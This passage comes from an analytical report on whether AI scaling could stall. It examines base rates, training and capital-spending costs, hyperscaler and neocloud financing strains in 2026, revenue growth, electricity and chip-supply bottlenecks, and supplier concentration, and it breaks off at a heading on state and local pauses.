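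AI Impacts itself sees one large reason for doubt. The benefits went mostly to the public, so the companies and officials who held back may have given up little. For instance, a vaccine maker might not have sold many more doses by finishing two months earlier. AI developers expect to keep much of the value they create, so they are less likely to hold back unless governments make them.

### Why a list of failures can't give a rate

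For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts searches for technologies that people resisted and then studies the most promising examples. This is a sensible way to learn how resistance works, but it can't show how common resistance is.

Histories of stalled technologies don't show how often technologies stall. A researcher who looks for stalled technologies could write up the same five whether 10 or 60 of every 100 technologies that needed steeply rising budgets had stalled. The histories can also mislead about causes. Suppose 10 of the 100 stalled, and costs ran out of control in all 10. Cost would look decisive. But if costs also ran out of control in 70 of the 90 that carried on, only 10 of the 80 technologies with runaway costs stalled. That is 12.5%, hardly more than the 10% for the whole group.

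The large comparisons suggest that rising costs or lost political support could really stall AI scaling. But research productivity fell in chips and corn while both kept improving, and most finished projects ran late or over budget, so neither problem is much of a warning that a technology is about to stall.

These collections have their own biases. Flyvbjerg counts only completed projects, which would exclude the Super Collider. In the other direction, Social Science Space's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects and Why* (2023) reports that he found it much easier to get information about failed projects than successful ones. Bloom and colleagues needed decades of steady measurements, which exist mainly for technologies that survived.

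### Is there a base rate for AI?

Project planners can improve their forecasts by looking up what similar projects actually cost, a method called reference class forecasting. Forecasting an AI stall this way would require a list of expensive, fast-growing technologies chosen without regard to what happened to them later. None of these collections is such a list, and people would disagree about what belonged on it. For example, microchips and Moon rockets both needed rapidly growing budgets but had very different customers.

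An alternative is to estimate the risk from AI's own history, though it provides little data. The field has had two major funding collapses in the 70 years since it got its name in 1956, which implies about a 13% chance of one in any five-year period. But governments paid for most of the early research, while today's funders are mainly companies and investors.

Another approach is Laplace's rule, an old formula for events that have not happened yet:

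chance of a stall in the next k years = k ÷ (n + k + 1)

Here n is the number of years without a stall. Counting from 2012, when neural networks took off, gives 14 years without a stall and a 25% chance of one in the next five. Counting from 2020, when OpenAI's researchers published their scaling laws, gives 42%. The two estimates differ only because of the starting year. These numbers are weak starting points, and a forecaster should be ready to abandon them in light of direct evidence about spending, supply and politics.

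Base rates are more useful for narrower questions, such as how much announced data-centre capacity will arrive on time. Based on the North American and European figures that Ansar and colleagues collected, a planner should expect roughly 50 to 70% of it to be on time.

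## What AI scaling costs and who pays for it

Companies spend most of their AI money on data centres and the chips inside them, and only a small part on training any one model. A company could therefore afford its next training run and still fail to raise the money for the machines it requires.

### The price of a training run

Estimates of how fast training costs are growing vary with the models and years they cover. Epoch AI's dashboard, which tracks leading language models, gives 3.5× a year. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covers the most compute-intensive models of every kind since 2016 and gives 2.4× a year, with a plausible range of 2.0× to 2.9×. It projects that the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. More recent growth looks slower. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the record cost of a training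 run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars after inflation, or about a doubling each year. The lull in pretraining after GPT-4 probably explains the slower pace.

Small differences in how fast training costs grow lead to a large gap by 2030. If the largest training run of 2026 costs $500 million, the largest run of 2030 would cost $8 billion with costs doubling each year, about $17 billion with costs growing 2.4× a year, and $75 billion at 3.5×. Amazon's operations generate $8 billion in cash in about three weeks, but would take half a year to generate $75 billion.

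These figures are amortised, which means they spread the cost of equipment over its life and count only the share used for the model. If a company buys $10 billion of chips that last five years and trains a model on them for three months, the model's share is one twentieth, or $500 million. But someone had to provide the whole $10 billion first. Cottier and colleagues found that chips and staff were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, while electricity was only a few per cent of the total.

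### Training, experiments and inference

A developer also pays for experiments, which test new methods, and for inference, the computing that runs finished models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for training and research and $2.7 billion on inference. The remaining $2.9 billion went to staff and everything else. The estimate relies on company projections that The Information obtained, and it does not separate final training runs from experiments. Epoch earlier estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that only a minority of it went to the final training runs of released models.

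Before giving up on a bigger model, a developer that runs short of money can therefore run fewer experiments, which slows progress in methods, or serve fewer customers, which reduces revenue.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on computing for 2026 is about $50 billion, three times the 2025 figure.

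OpenAI does not plan to keep up this pace. Hess (2026) reports in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* that the company raised its projected computing spending by 2030 from $600 billion to $750 billion. If the new total covers the five years from 2026 and starts from this year's $50 billion, spending needs to grow only about 57% a year. Tripling every year would cost about $6 trillion over the same period. Spending growth would therefore slow markedly even under a plan that some investors already consider too large.

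### What the hyperscalers spend

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, much of it owned by hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. Those four companies' capital expenditure (capex), their spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, will exceed $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 figure, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Some of that pays for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud servers. *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (IEEE ComSoc, 2025) put the share tied directly to AI at about 75%.

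In July the bank UBS estimated that hyperscalers' capital spending would rise 76% in 2026, to $673 billion. It expected growth to slow to 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028 (Masoni 2026, *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). The table compares that forecast with continued growth of 76% a year.

| Year | 76% growth every year | UBS forecast, July 2026 |
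|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $673 billion | $673 billion |
| 2027 | $1.2 trillion | $840 billion |
| 2028 | $2.1 trillion | $890 billion |
| 2029 | $3.7 trillion | |
| 2030 | $6.5 trillion | |

The US economy produces roughly $32 trillion a year, so $6.5 trillion would be about a fifth of it. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) puts the AI build-out at 3.6% of US GDP, already above the peaks of earlier investment booms, which were 2.2% for the railways, 1.1% for the internet and telecoms, and 0.5% for electrification. Nobody expects AI spending to reach 20%, and the disagreement is about how soon and how sharply its growth will fall.

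Under the UBS forecast, growth in computing would slow but not stall. If spending rose by 6% in 2028 and each dollar bought 49% more computing, companies would add about 58% more computing power that year than in 2027 (1.06 × 1.49 ≈ 1.58). New AI computing has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year.

Other forecasters expect much stronger spending in 2027. The research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to spend $957 billion in 2026 and 60% more in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. It had earlier forecast a 50% increase for 2027. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects more than $1 trillion for the American hyperscalers that year. *Google TPU surge and Meta capacity push fuel CSP capex wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that Google has said it will raise its capex again in 2027.

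### Where the money comes from

Until recently the hyperscalers paid for nearly everything from operating cash flow, the cash that their businesses generate before any investment. What remains after investment is free cash flow:

free cash flow = operating cash flow − capital expenditure

Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026. Operating cash flow was growing 23% a year and capex 70%, so capex would catch up with cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 and be 38% higher a year later (1.70 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.38). Oracle's capex already exceeded its cash flow, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028. All five companies are still profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its life, but they have to pay the builders now. Epoch stresses that it only extended past trends and did not model any extra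 cash that the new data centres might earn.

A company that spends more than it takes in can sell new shares, as Alphabet recently did to raise $85 billion, according to The Decoder. It can also sell bonds, as Amazon has done, or commit to years of rent on a data centre that another company builds and owns. FactSet (2026) describes all five hyperscalers as turning increasingly to debt, new shares and large leases. Leases make spending harder to follow. A company pays little cash when it signs one, so Epoch's measure largely misses the commitment.

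Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and Nscale, that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. They have no advertising or retail business to draw on. In a typical chip-backed loan, the neocloud signs a customer and moves the chips and the customer's contract into a subsidiary, which then borrows. The customer's payments go to the lenders first, and if the payments stop, the lenders can take the chips.

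Chips are poor security for a long loan because they lose value quickly. Suppose a neocloud borrows 80% of the chips' price and repays it evenly over five years. If chips lose value as fast as newer ones improve, they are worth about 45% of their price after two years, when the neocloud still owes 48%. If they sit idle for the first year waiting for electricity, and the neocloud repays nothing during that time, they are worth 67% at the end of the year and it still owes 80%. The current chip shortage reduces this risk because old chips rent well when new ones are scarce. But lenders are relying more on the neocloud's customer than on the chips for repayment.

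Neoclouds' customers are often AI developers, which also rely on outside investors. Gibson (2026), in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure*, reports that Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026. Gibson also quotes the research firm GlobalData, which warns that a backlog of orders is not cash because neoclouds have to borrow tens of billions of dollars before they can deliver. Haynes Boone's *Moerdler in Bisnow* (2026) notes that neoclouds sign long leases on buildings but shorter contracts with their customers. WeWork, the office-rental company that went bankrupt in 2023, had the same mismatch.

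Larger borrowers increasingly need someone else's guarantee. Park reports in the news site Forkast that Anthropic has been arranging a $15 billion package for a site in Hubbard, Texas, made up of bank loans with guarantees from chip suppliers. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, also invests directly in neoclouds that buy its products. GlobalData points out that such support helps neoclouds borrow but could spread the damage if demand weakened, because chipmakers, neoclouds, customers and lenders would all lose money.

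### The strain in autumn 2026

Lenders began to pull back in the summer. Masoni reports that in June the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that disappointing returns could suddenly cut off financing and turn the boom into a long slump. In February investors offered to buy nearly five times as many bonds as the big technology companies were selling, but by July they offered to buy less than twice as many, according to an economist at the investment firm Apollo whom Masoni quotes. Parekh reports that worldwide AI debt issuance fell about 80%, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Large bond sales are irregular, so two months can't establish a trend, but a fall this large is some evidence of one.

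In mid-October, CoreWeave's shares fell 15% and Oracle's fell 9% after Barclays questioned when businesses would start to spend heavily on AI, according to Kobie's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (2026). Around the same time, The Information asked in *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* how many young cloud companies the market, and Nvidia, could support.

On 28 October Alphabet reported third-quarter capex of $51.4 billion and negative free cash flow of $9 billion. Its operations generated about $42 billion, so it had to cover the rest from savings or outside money. Epoch's trends implied that this would not happen until early 2027. *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 13%, erasing $500 billion of market value, even though its revenue had grown 25%. Amazon came close to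 the same position earlier in the year. By the first quarter, its free cash flow over 12 months had shrunk from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion (The Next Web, 2026).

The neoclouds are in more serious trouble. *Bloomberg Intelligence Slashes Neocloud Spending Outlook 40%* (Prior, 2026) reports that some CoreWeave bonds were yielding around 18% by early December, compared with about 5% for similar US government bonds. A bond's yield is the return a buyer would get at today's price, so it shows roughly what similar new borrowing would cost. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. Interest on the full $38 billion would be $1.9 billion a year at 5% and $6.8 billion at 18%. Loans secured on chips usually cost less than ordinary bonds, so CoreWeave would not pay 18% on everything, but no neocloud could expand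 far at that rate.

CoreWeave sold shares instead. The trading firm Jane Street agreed to buy $3 billion of them, after investing $1 billion in April, and Nvidia invested $2 billion earlier in the year, according to 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026). At Epoch's price, $3 billion pays for less than a tenth of a gigawatt.

In early December, Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, cut its forecast of neocloud capital spending for 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion. The new total still averages almost $190 billion a year. Among news reports of the forecast, 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026) and Prior give the four-year period, while 何 (2026), in *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩*, describes the total only as spending up to 2030.

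Expensive borrowing, difficulty getting permits and slow construction led to the cut. Mandeep Singh, one of the analysts, said that almost all the conditions that had favoured rapid expansion until mid-2026 had since weakened, according to 何. Bloomberg Intelligence also lowered its data-centre spending forecasts by 11% for Microsoft and 2% for Amazon, partly because of politics after the US midterm elections. It expects combined capex growth for hyperscalers and neoclouds to fall from about 40% in 2027 to 7–9% in 2028, close to the 6% that UBS forecast for hyperscalers in July.

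Investors reacted to the cut by favouring rich companies over indebted ones. According to Prior, shares in Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rose on 7 December, while those in CoreWeave, Oracle, Nebius and IREN fell. This looks more like the industry consolidating than costs halting AI scaling. GlobalData expects weaker neoclouds to merge or find buyers, much as the bankrupt fibre networks did. AI developers would still suffer if a neocloud failed before finishing a data centre they were counting on.

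### Whether revenue can catch up

Unlike the telecoms companies of the late 1990s, the leading AI developers have customers whose spending is growing very fast. Analysts usually quote the developers' revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at more than $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Their combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in about eight months.

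Anthropic's revenue looks larger relative to OpenAI's because the two companies count cloud sales differently. When a customer buys either company's models through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only its share.

Anthropic's revenue now appears to exceed its spending on computing. In 2025 it spent about $6.8 billion on computing and expected revenue of $4.5 billion, or roughly $1.50 of spending for each dollar earned. It now spends close to $40 billion a year on computing and has a revenue run rate of $65 billion, or about 60 cents for each dollar earned. The comparison is rough because the 2025 figures rely on a company projection, while the 2026 figures rely on an annualised quarter and a press report. OpenAI's $50 billion computing bill for 2026 is still larger than its revenue run rate was in August.

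Cloud revenue has grown too. Alphabet's third-quarter results showed that Google Cloud's revenue had doubled in a year, and Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion in the 12 months to March. But some of this money is counted twice. Anthropic, a large Google Cloud customer, pays partly with money from investors, including Google. Cloud revenue from AI developers shows that they can still raise and spend money, but only revenue from their own customers can show whether the spending is worthwhile.

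If AI capex levelled off at $670 billion a year, three quarters of the UBS figure for 2028, then after one equipment lifetime the industry would be using up $670 billion of equipment a year. It would need at least that much revenue to keep replacing the equipment, before paying for electricity or staff. An estimate cited by You and Bye has the whole generative AI market approaching $200 billion a year, so revenue would have to more than triple.

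This would take a little over a year if revenue kept tripling annually, about three years at 50% growth, and more than six at 20%. The estimate may leave out what hyperscalers gain by using AI to sell more advertising and other products, in which case the true requirement is somewhat lower. Lenders can probably wait three years, though the telecoms lenders of the 1990s had less time than that.

Growth shows signs of slowing. The two leading developers nearly doubled their combined run rate in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double it again, although You and Bye warn against taking such uncertain figures literally. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to tighter financing, delayed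 data centres and developers adding subscription revenue more slowly. Barclays estimated that businesses devote just 5% of their IT budgets to AI, which could mean either weak demand or a lot of room to grow.

Shortages are the best evidence on the other side. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that companies renting out chips have customers lined up for years. Two Epoch researchers estimated in the spring that the world's capacity to run AI models was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Demand has so far outrun supply, which is partly why Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts blamed money and permits rather than weak demand for the slowdown they expect.

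Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argued in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier AI, based on Anthropic's success in funding its data centres. The bond market weakened considerably afterwards. The argument still seems to hold for companies with strong revenue or rich backers, but no longer for several of the neoclouds that some developers depend on.

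### Earlier warnings of a cost wall

In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser published a report on the limits of scaling for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). OpenAI had found that the computing used in record-setting AI models doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser calculated that if this continued, the largest model would cost as much as the annual output of the United States by about 2026. They concluded that the trend would break within a few years at most and might already be breaking.

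They were right that the trend would not last. Training compute has since grown about fivefold a year, less than half the earlier rate, and the most expensive run costs hundreds of millions of dollars rather than tens of trillions. AI still advanced from GPT-3 to today's models, and better methods made up for part of the slower growth in compute.

The $6.5 trillion in the table above comes from the same kind of calculation as CSET's and has the same limits. Hyperscaler spending will not grow 76% a year until 2030, but the calculation doesn't show whether growth will settle at 25% or at zero, or whether models will keep improving.

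In 2024, Bertin Martens of Bruegel, an economic research group in Brussels, described a tension between exploding investment costs in AI and slow productivity growth. He was concerned about whether AI would earn enough to justify each larger investment. The leading developers' revenue has since grown far faster than most people expected, but so has spending. The concern is also more serious now because of how companies fund that spending. In 2024 the hyperscalers could pay for AI out of spare cash, so a disappointing year would only have reduced their profits. Alphabet can no longer cover its AI investment this way, and CoreWeave has never been able to.

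### How far to trust the forecasts

Analysts have mostly underestimated AI capex. Their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc forecast 36% growth, about half the rate UBS estimated seven months later for a slightly different group of companies. Analysts' forecasts of 2027 spending by the 14 largest listed data-centre developers rose 56% in the six months to February 2026, according to BNEF, an energy research firm.

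Extending the trend worked better over short periods. In February Epoch projected hyperscaler spending of $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and the companies spent $156.1 billion. But this method can't predict when a trend will end, and in telecoms it would have worked very well only until 2000.

The recent cuts carry some information because they come from analysts who were raising their forecasts not long ago. The new forecasts could still be too low, as earlier ones usually were, and TrendForce raised its 2027 forecast as recently as October. Forecasts for 2029 and 2030 deserve little weight either way, because they depend on interest rates, elections and models that don't exist yet.

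Capex figures also lag behind companies' decisions. Large data centres take so long to build that much of the 2026 spending follows decisions made in 2024 and 2025, and capex could keep rising after companies stopped ordering new buildings. Bond yields and debt issuance respond within days, but they can also alarm investors without good reason. As of December 2026, capex is still rising while the bond market measures have worsened, which is consistent with either the start of a slowdown or a brief scare.

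Spending more does not always buy more computing. Epoch AI reports that memory accounted for 63% of the cost of AI chip components in 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, and Barclays thinks some equipment makers' strong sales reflect expensive memory more than new demand. If prices keep rising, capital spending could set records while growth in computing slows. A developer could keep scaling on a smaller budget if prices fall.

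Hyperscalers do not report how much of their equipment they use to train frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic together use only a small part of the world's AI computing, so hyperscalers could cut their total spending sharply and still supply the largest training runs. They could also keep total spending steady but use more of their chips to serve paying customers, which would slow frontier training without showing up in their accounts.

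## Electricity, chips and dependence on a few suppliers

An AI company that doubled its budget tomorrow would wait years for the full benefit. Computing power requires chips, buildings and electricity, and the makers of chips and power equipment already have long backlogs. Until they expand production, extra spending mostly raises prices and determines which buyers get the existing output.

### From an empty site to a working data centre

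A data centre that draws one gigawatt (GW) uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. Before a utility can supply that much, it has to check whether the local lines and substations can carry the load, and it often has to build new ones. According to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, more than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide are stuck in queues for a grid connection. Many of them are power plants and batteries, so the queues delay new supply as well as new demand.

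The IEA thinks grid operators could connect up to 1,600 GW of these projects fairly soon by getting more out of existing lines and offering flexible terms. A data centre on flexible terms agrees to draw less power at the busiest hours, for example by switching to its own batteries. Without such arrangements, customers can give up waiting. Parekh cites a Telegraph report that Microsoft has pulled out as the main customer for a data centre that the neocloud Nscale plans in Essex, where the grid is unlikely to deliver power until the 2030s. Nscale says its relationship with Microsoft has not changed.

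Power equipment is also slow to arrive. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Data centers and AI*, reports that transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, used to take 6 to 12 months to deliver and now take two to four years. These figures are second-hand, but they fit a chart in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), which puts the main bottlenecks at roughly two to six years.

Some developers avoid the grid by installing gas generators on site, and in parts of the United States regulators now refuse connections to projects that don't supply their own power. But developers then have to wait for turbines instead. Orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency* reports that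 advanced turbines are sold out years ahead, because only a few foundries can make blades that survive the heat. The IEA doubts that on-site generation is faster for large data centres, and expects it to supply only 15 to 27 GW by 2030. Emissions from gas also add to the industry's political problems. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, attributes the increase mainly to AI's need for energy.

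Chips depend on a chain of suppliers. A factory etches the processor, a memory maker supplies stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging plant joins the two. A shortage at any stage limits the number of finished chips. The IEA lists both memory and packaging among the bottlenecks, so more processors alone would not help.

| Step | Typical wait | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| New high-voltage line or substation | about 4–6 years | O'Sullivan |
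| Large transformer | 2–4 years, and up to 5 for the biggest | O'Sullivan |
| Large power plant | 2–3 years, though 2–6 in the past | Epoch AI |
| Data centre costing about $3 billion | 1–2 years | Epoch AI |
| Data centre costing $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | Epoch AI |
| Order for tens of thousands of chips | about 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Major upgrade of an existing chip factory | about 2 years | Epoch AI |
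| New leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years | Epoch AI |

A developer can start most of these steps at the same time, so the slowest one sets the opening date. If the building takes two years, the transformers take three and a new power line takes five, the building stands empty for three years unless the developer finds other electricity. The waits add up only when one step depends on another, for example when a lender won't pay for the building until the utility has promised a connection.

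Installation can be fast. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in Tennessee, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years. Developers also open large sites one building at a time, so the first chips can start running long before the last ones arrive.

### Why larger expansions take longer

Epoch AI used lead times like those in the table to estimate that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. Its researchers asked which obstacle a company meets at each level of investment, from renting chips for less than $30 million to paying for a new chip factory at about $300 billion. They then plotted the wait against investment, with investment on a logarithmic scale. A straight line through the points rises by about one year for each tenfold increase.

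The fit is loose because it rests on about six points, most of them judgements rather than measurements, and the $300 billion factory strongly affects the slope. The same article also gives eight months per tenfold increase as if that were its central estimate, and describes four months as plausible.

A fixed delay wouldn't slow growth at all, because companies could order earlier. Growth slows only if each order takes longer than the last. Suppose a company's orders grow 2.2-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI. That is about a third of a tenfold increase (log₁₀ 2.2 ≈ 0.34), so each year's order takes about 0.34 years longer to arrive than the one before. Orders placed 12 months apart then arrive about 16 months apart:

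growth in working computing = 2.2^(1 ÷ 1.34) ≈ 1.8× a year

With eight months per tenfold increase the result is 1.9×, and with four months it is 2.0×. On this simple model, longer lead times slow scaling but come nowhere near stalling it. Epoch AI's own extrapolation is more pessimistic, moving a trillion-dollar cluster from 2030 to 2035, because the delays accumulate as the scale grows.

Budgets show little sign of this slowdown so far. OpenAI's threefold increase this year is well above the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI took as its starting point, though part of the increase is due to more expensive memory. In 2025, Epoch AI also estimated that developers could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by moving chips from other work, so they may soon run out of chips to move.

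### What will be running by 2030

In its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, the IEA projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). They used 485 TWh in 2025. The projection comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, which includes firmly developed policies even if they are not yet in force, but does not assume that governments will meet all their pledges (Evans, 2026, *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*).

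Doubling in five years means growth of about 16% a year, but data-centre demand grew almost 20% in 2025. At that pace it would reach about 1,200 TWh by 2030. The IEA therefore expects growth to slow, and it attributes the slowdown to shortages. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, the IEA left its outlook to 2030 close to the previous year's, even though technology companies were spending far more. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* adds that the outcome also depends on investors' expectations and the cost of finance.

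The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), reports that the world invested $565 billion in data centres in 2025 and that the IEA expects a total of about $4 trillion by 2030. If that total covers 2026 to 2030, it averages $800 billion a year. Four hyperscalers will spend more than $720 billion in 2026, though not all of it on data centres. The IEA's total would therefore allow only modest growth in spending after 2026.

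The IEA uses satellite images to follow 93 large AI sites, whose combined capacity would be around 50 GW. That is roughly Great Britain's peak electricity demand, a comparison also made in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026). 金融界 reports that the images show data-centre capacity growing about tenfold within two years. AI accounts for about three quarters of the expected growth in data-centre electricity use, or roughly 390 of the extra 515 TWh. At full power all year, 50 GW would use 438 TWh. For the projection to hold, nearly all of these sites, or others of similar size, must therefore be finished and heavily used by 2030.

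In some markets, planned data centers would need more electricity than the local system now supplies at its peak. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) names Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland as places where plans far exceed what the grid can support. Developers will not build everything they have planned, because they often apply in several places for a single project, and some plans have no customer or financing.

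The research firm Bernstein estimated in October that only about 35% of the planned US pipeline is credible, according to Parekh. This is lower than the 50 to 70% on-time rate that past deliveries suggest, partly because Bernstein's estimate covers a much looser set of plans, which makes it the better guide to announcements. Sites with construction visible by satellite are more likely to be completed than either figure implies. If only 35% of the 93 sites were ever finished, they would add at most about 150 TWh a year, well under half of the growth that the IEA expects from AI.

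### How few suppliers there are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the strongest models, with a few American and Chinese companies some months behind. They all depend on even fewer suppliers. By most estimates, Nvidia's chips provide more than half of the world's AI computing power, and most of the rest comes from chips that Google, Amazon and AMD design. TSMC manufactures nearly all of these chips, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the EUV lithography machines used to produce advanced chips.

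The data centres are much less concentrated. In 2025 the largest AI supercomputer that Epoch AI knew of, Colossus, needed about 0.3 GW. The data centre developer Crusoe planned to expand a campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 GW by 2026, two years after construction began, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana should exceed 1.5 GW in 2029 or 2030. Even Hyperion would equal only about 3% of the capacity that the IEA is tracking by satellite. Losing one site could prevent an AI developer from building its next model, but other developers would continue.

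| Part of the supply chain | Main suppliers | How long a replacement would take |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Months, if a follower can get the chips |
| Large AI data centres | Dozens of owners | 1–3 years per site |
| Advanced processors | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel behind | 4–5 years for a new factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Probably years, since it also needs new factories |
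| EUV machines | ASML | Unknown, but ASML needed 20 years to develop them |

### What a war, an export rule or a bankruptcy would stop

The war in the Middle East recently disrupted shipments of liquefied natural gas through the Strait of Hormuz, in what the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* reports that gas prices in Asia and Europe reached their highest levels since the crisis of 2022–23. It still forecasts that world electricity demand will grow 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, faster than in 2025, and the main scenarios in its November outlook hardly changed.

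Higher electricity prices add little to the cost of AI because hardware costs so much more. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses 8.8 TWh, which costs about $530 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. Such a site costs $38 billion, or $7.6 billion a year over five years, plus $0.9 billion a year in running costs. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the yearly total by about 6%.

A physical shortage in Taiwan would be far worse. Taiwan generates close to half its electricity from imported gas, and before the war more than a quarter of that gas came from Qatar, whose tankers pass through the Strait of Hormuz. A blockade or war that closed TSMC's factories would stop nearly all new supply of advanced AI chips outside China. Developers would keep the chips they already had, but the total would stop growing until other factories could take over. TSMC's Arizona plant, which took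 about three years to build, would make up some of the loss but can't replace the Taiwanese factories. Of the events considered here, this is the most likely to cause a stall rather than a slowdown.

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell EUV machines there. Chinese developers have still stayed months rather than years behind, as Z.ai's results on tests of hacking skill showed in October. This suggests that an incomplete embargo slows a country's developers without stopping them. It is only weak evidence of what a complete cut-off would do, because Washington has sometimes loosened the rules and Chinese companies could stockpile chips or rent them abroad.

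If a data-centre owner went bankrupt, its working data centres would probably be affected least. CoreWeave runs 51 data centres and has $72 billion of liabilities, and in October bond investors saw a more than 60% chance that it would miss a payment, according to Parekh. If it failed, its lenders would have good reason to keep the machines running. Unfinished sites are more vulnerable. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips working in August and plans nearly 500,000. SB Energy, a developer controlled by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has not completed a single data centre but has contracts worth $430 billion, mostly with OpenAI.

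Those contracts also make the builders dependent on their customers. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of Nscale's contracts, and Anthropic can cancel its $45 billion deal if a large project in West Virginia is late. If OpenAI or Anthropic ran short of money, several builders would lose most of their expected income at once, and power and chip suppliers would lose orders soon afterwards. The failure of a leading AI developer therefore looks more dangerous to future supply than the failure of any one neocloud.

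### How concentration can keep progress going

The same few companies also make it possible to afford the next generation of chipmaking technology. TSMC, for example, spreads the cost of each factory across many customers. If ten chipmakers split those orders, each might be too small to pay for the next generation. Large customers can also help by paying early or promising to buy, and rich hyperscalers can make such promises more credibly than start-ups can.

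Suppliers that have survived earlier busts expand carefully. A company that approves a leading-edge factory today has to guess how many AI chips customers will want in 2031. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. In 2024 TSMC made the equivalent of only one to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Epoch AI estimates that a $300 billion investment in computing might require tens or hundreds of millions.

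Chipmakers' caution about building factories limits how fast AI can scale while demand is strong, but it would probably make a collapse less damaging. If AI spending fell sharply, chipmakers that had built fewer factories would have less debt and less idle equipment, and could more easily pay for the next generation of chips. Data centre builders have been much less careful, and many depend on the same few customers.

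## Public opposition, regulation and government support

Suppliers will make more chips and transformers if buyers keep paying, but developers can't build data centres without permits. Governments can hold back AI by denying those permits, restricting the models themselves, or withdrawing the tax breaks and goodwill that helped the industry grow. In the United States, opponents have so far had the most success against data centres.

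### State and local pauses

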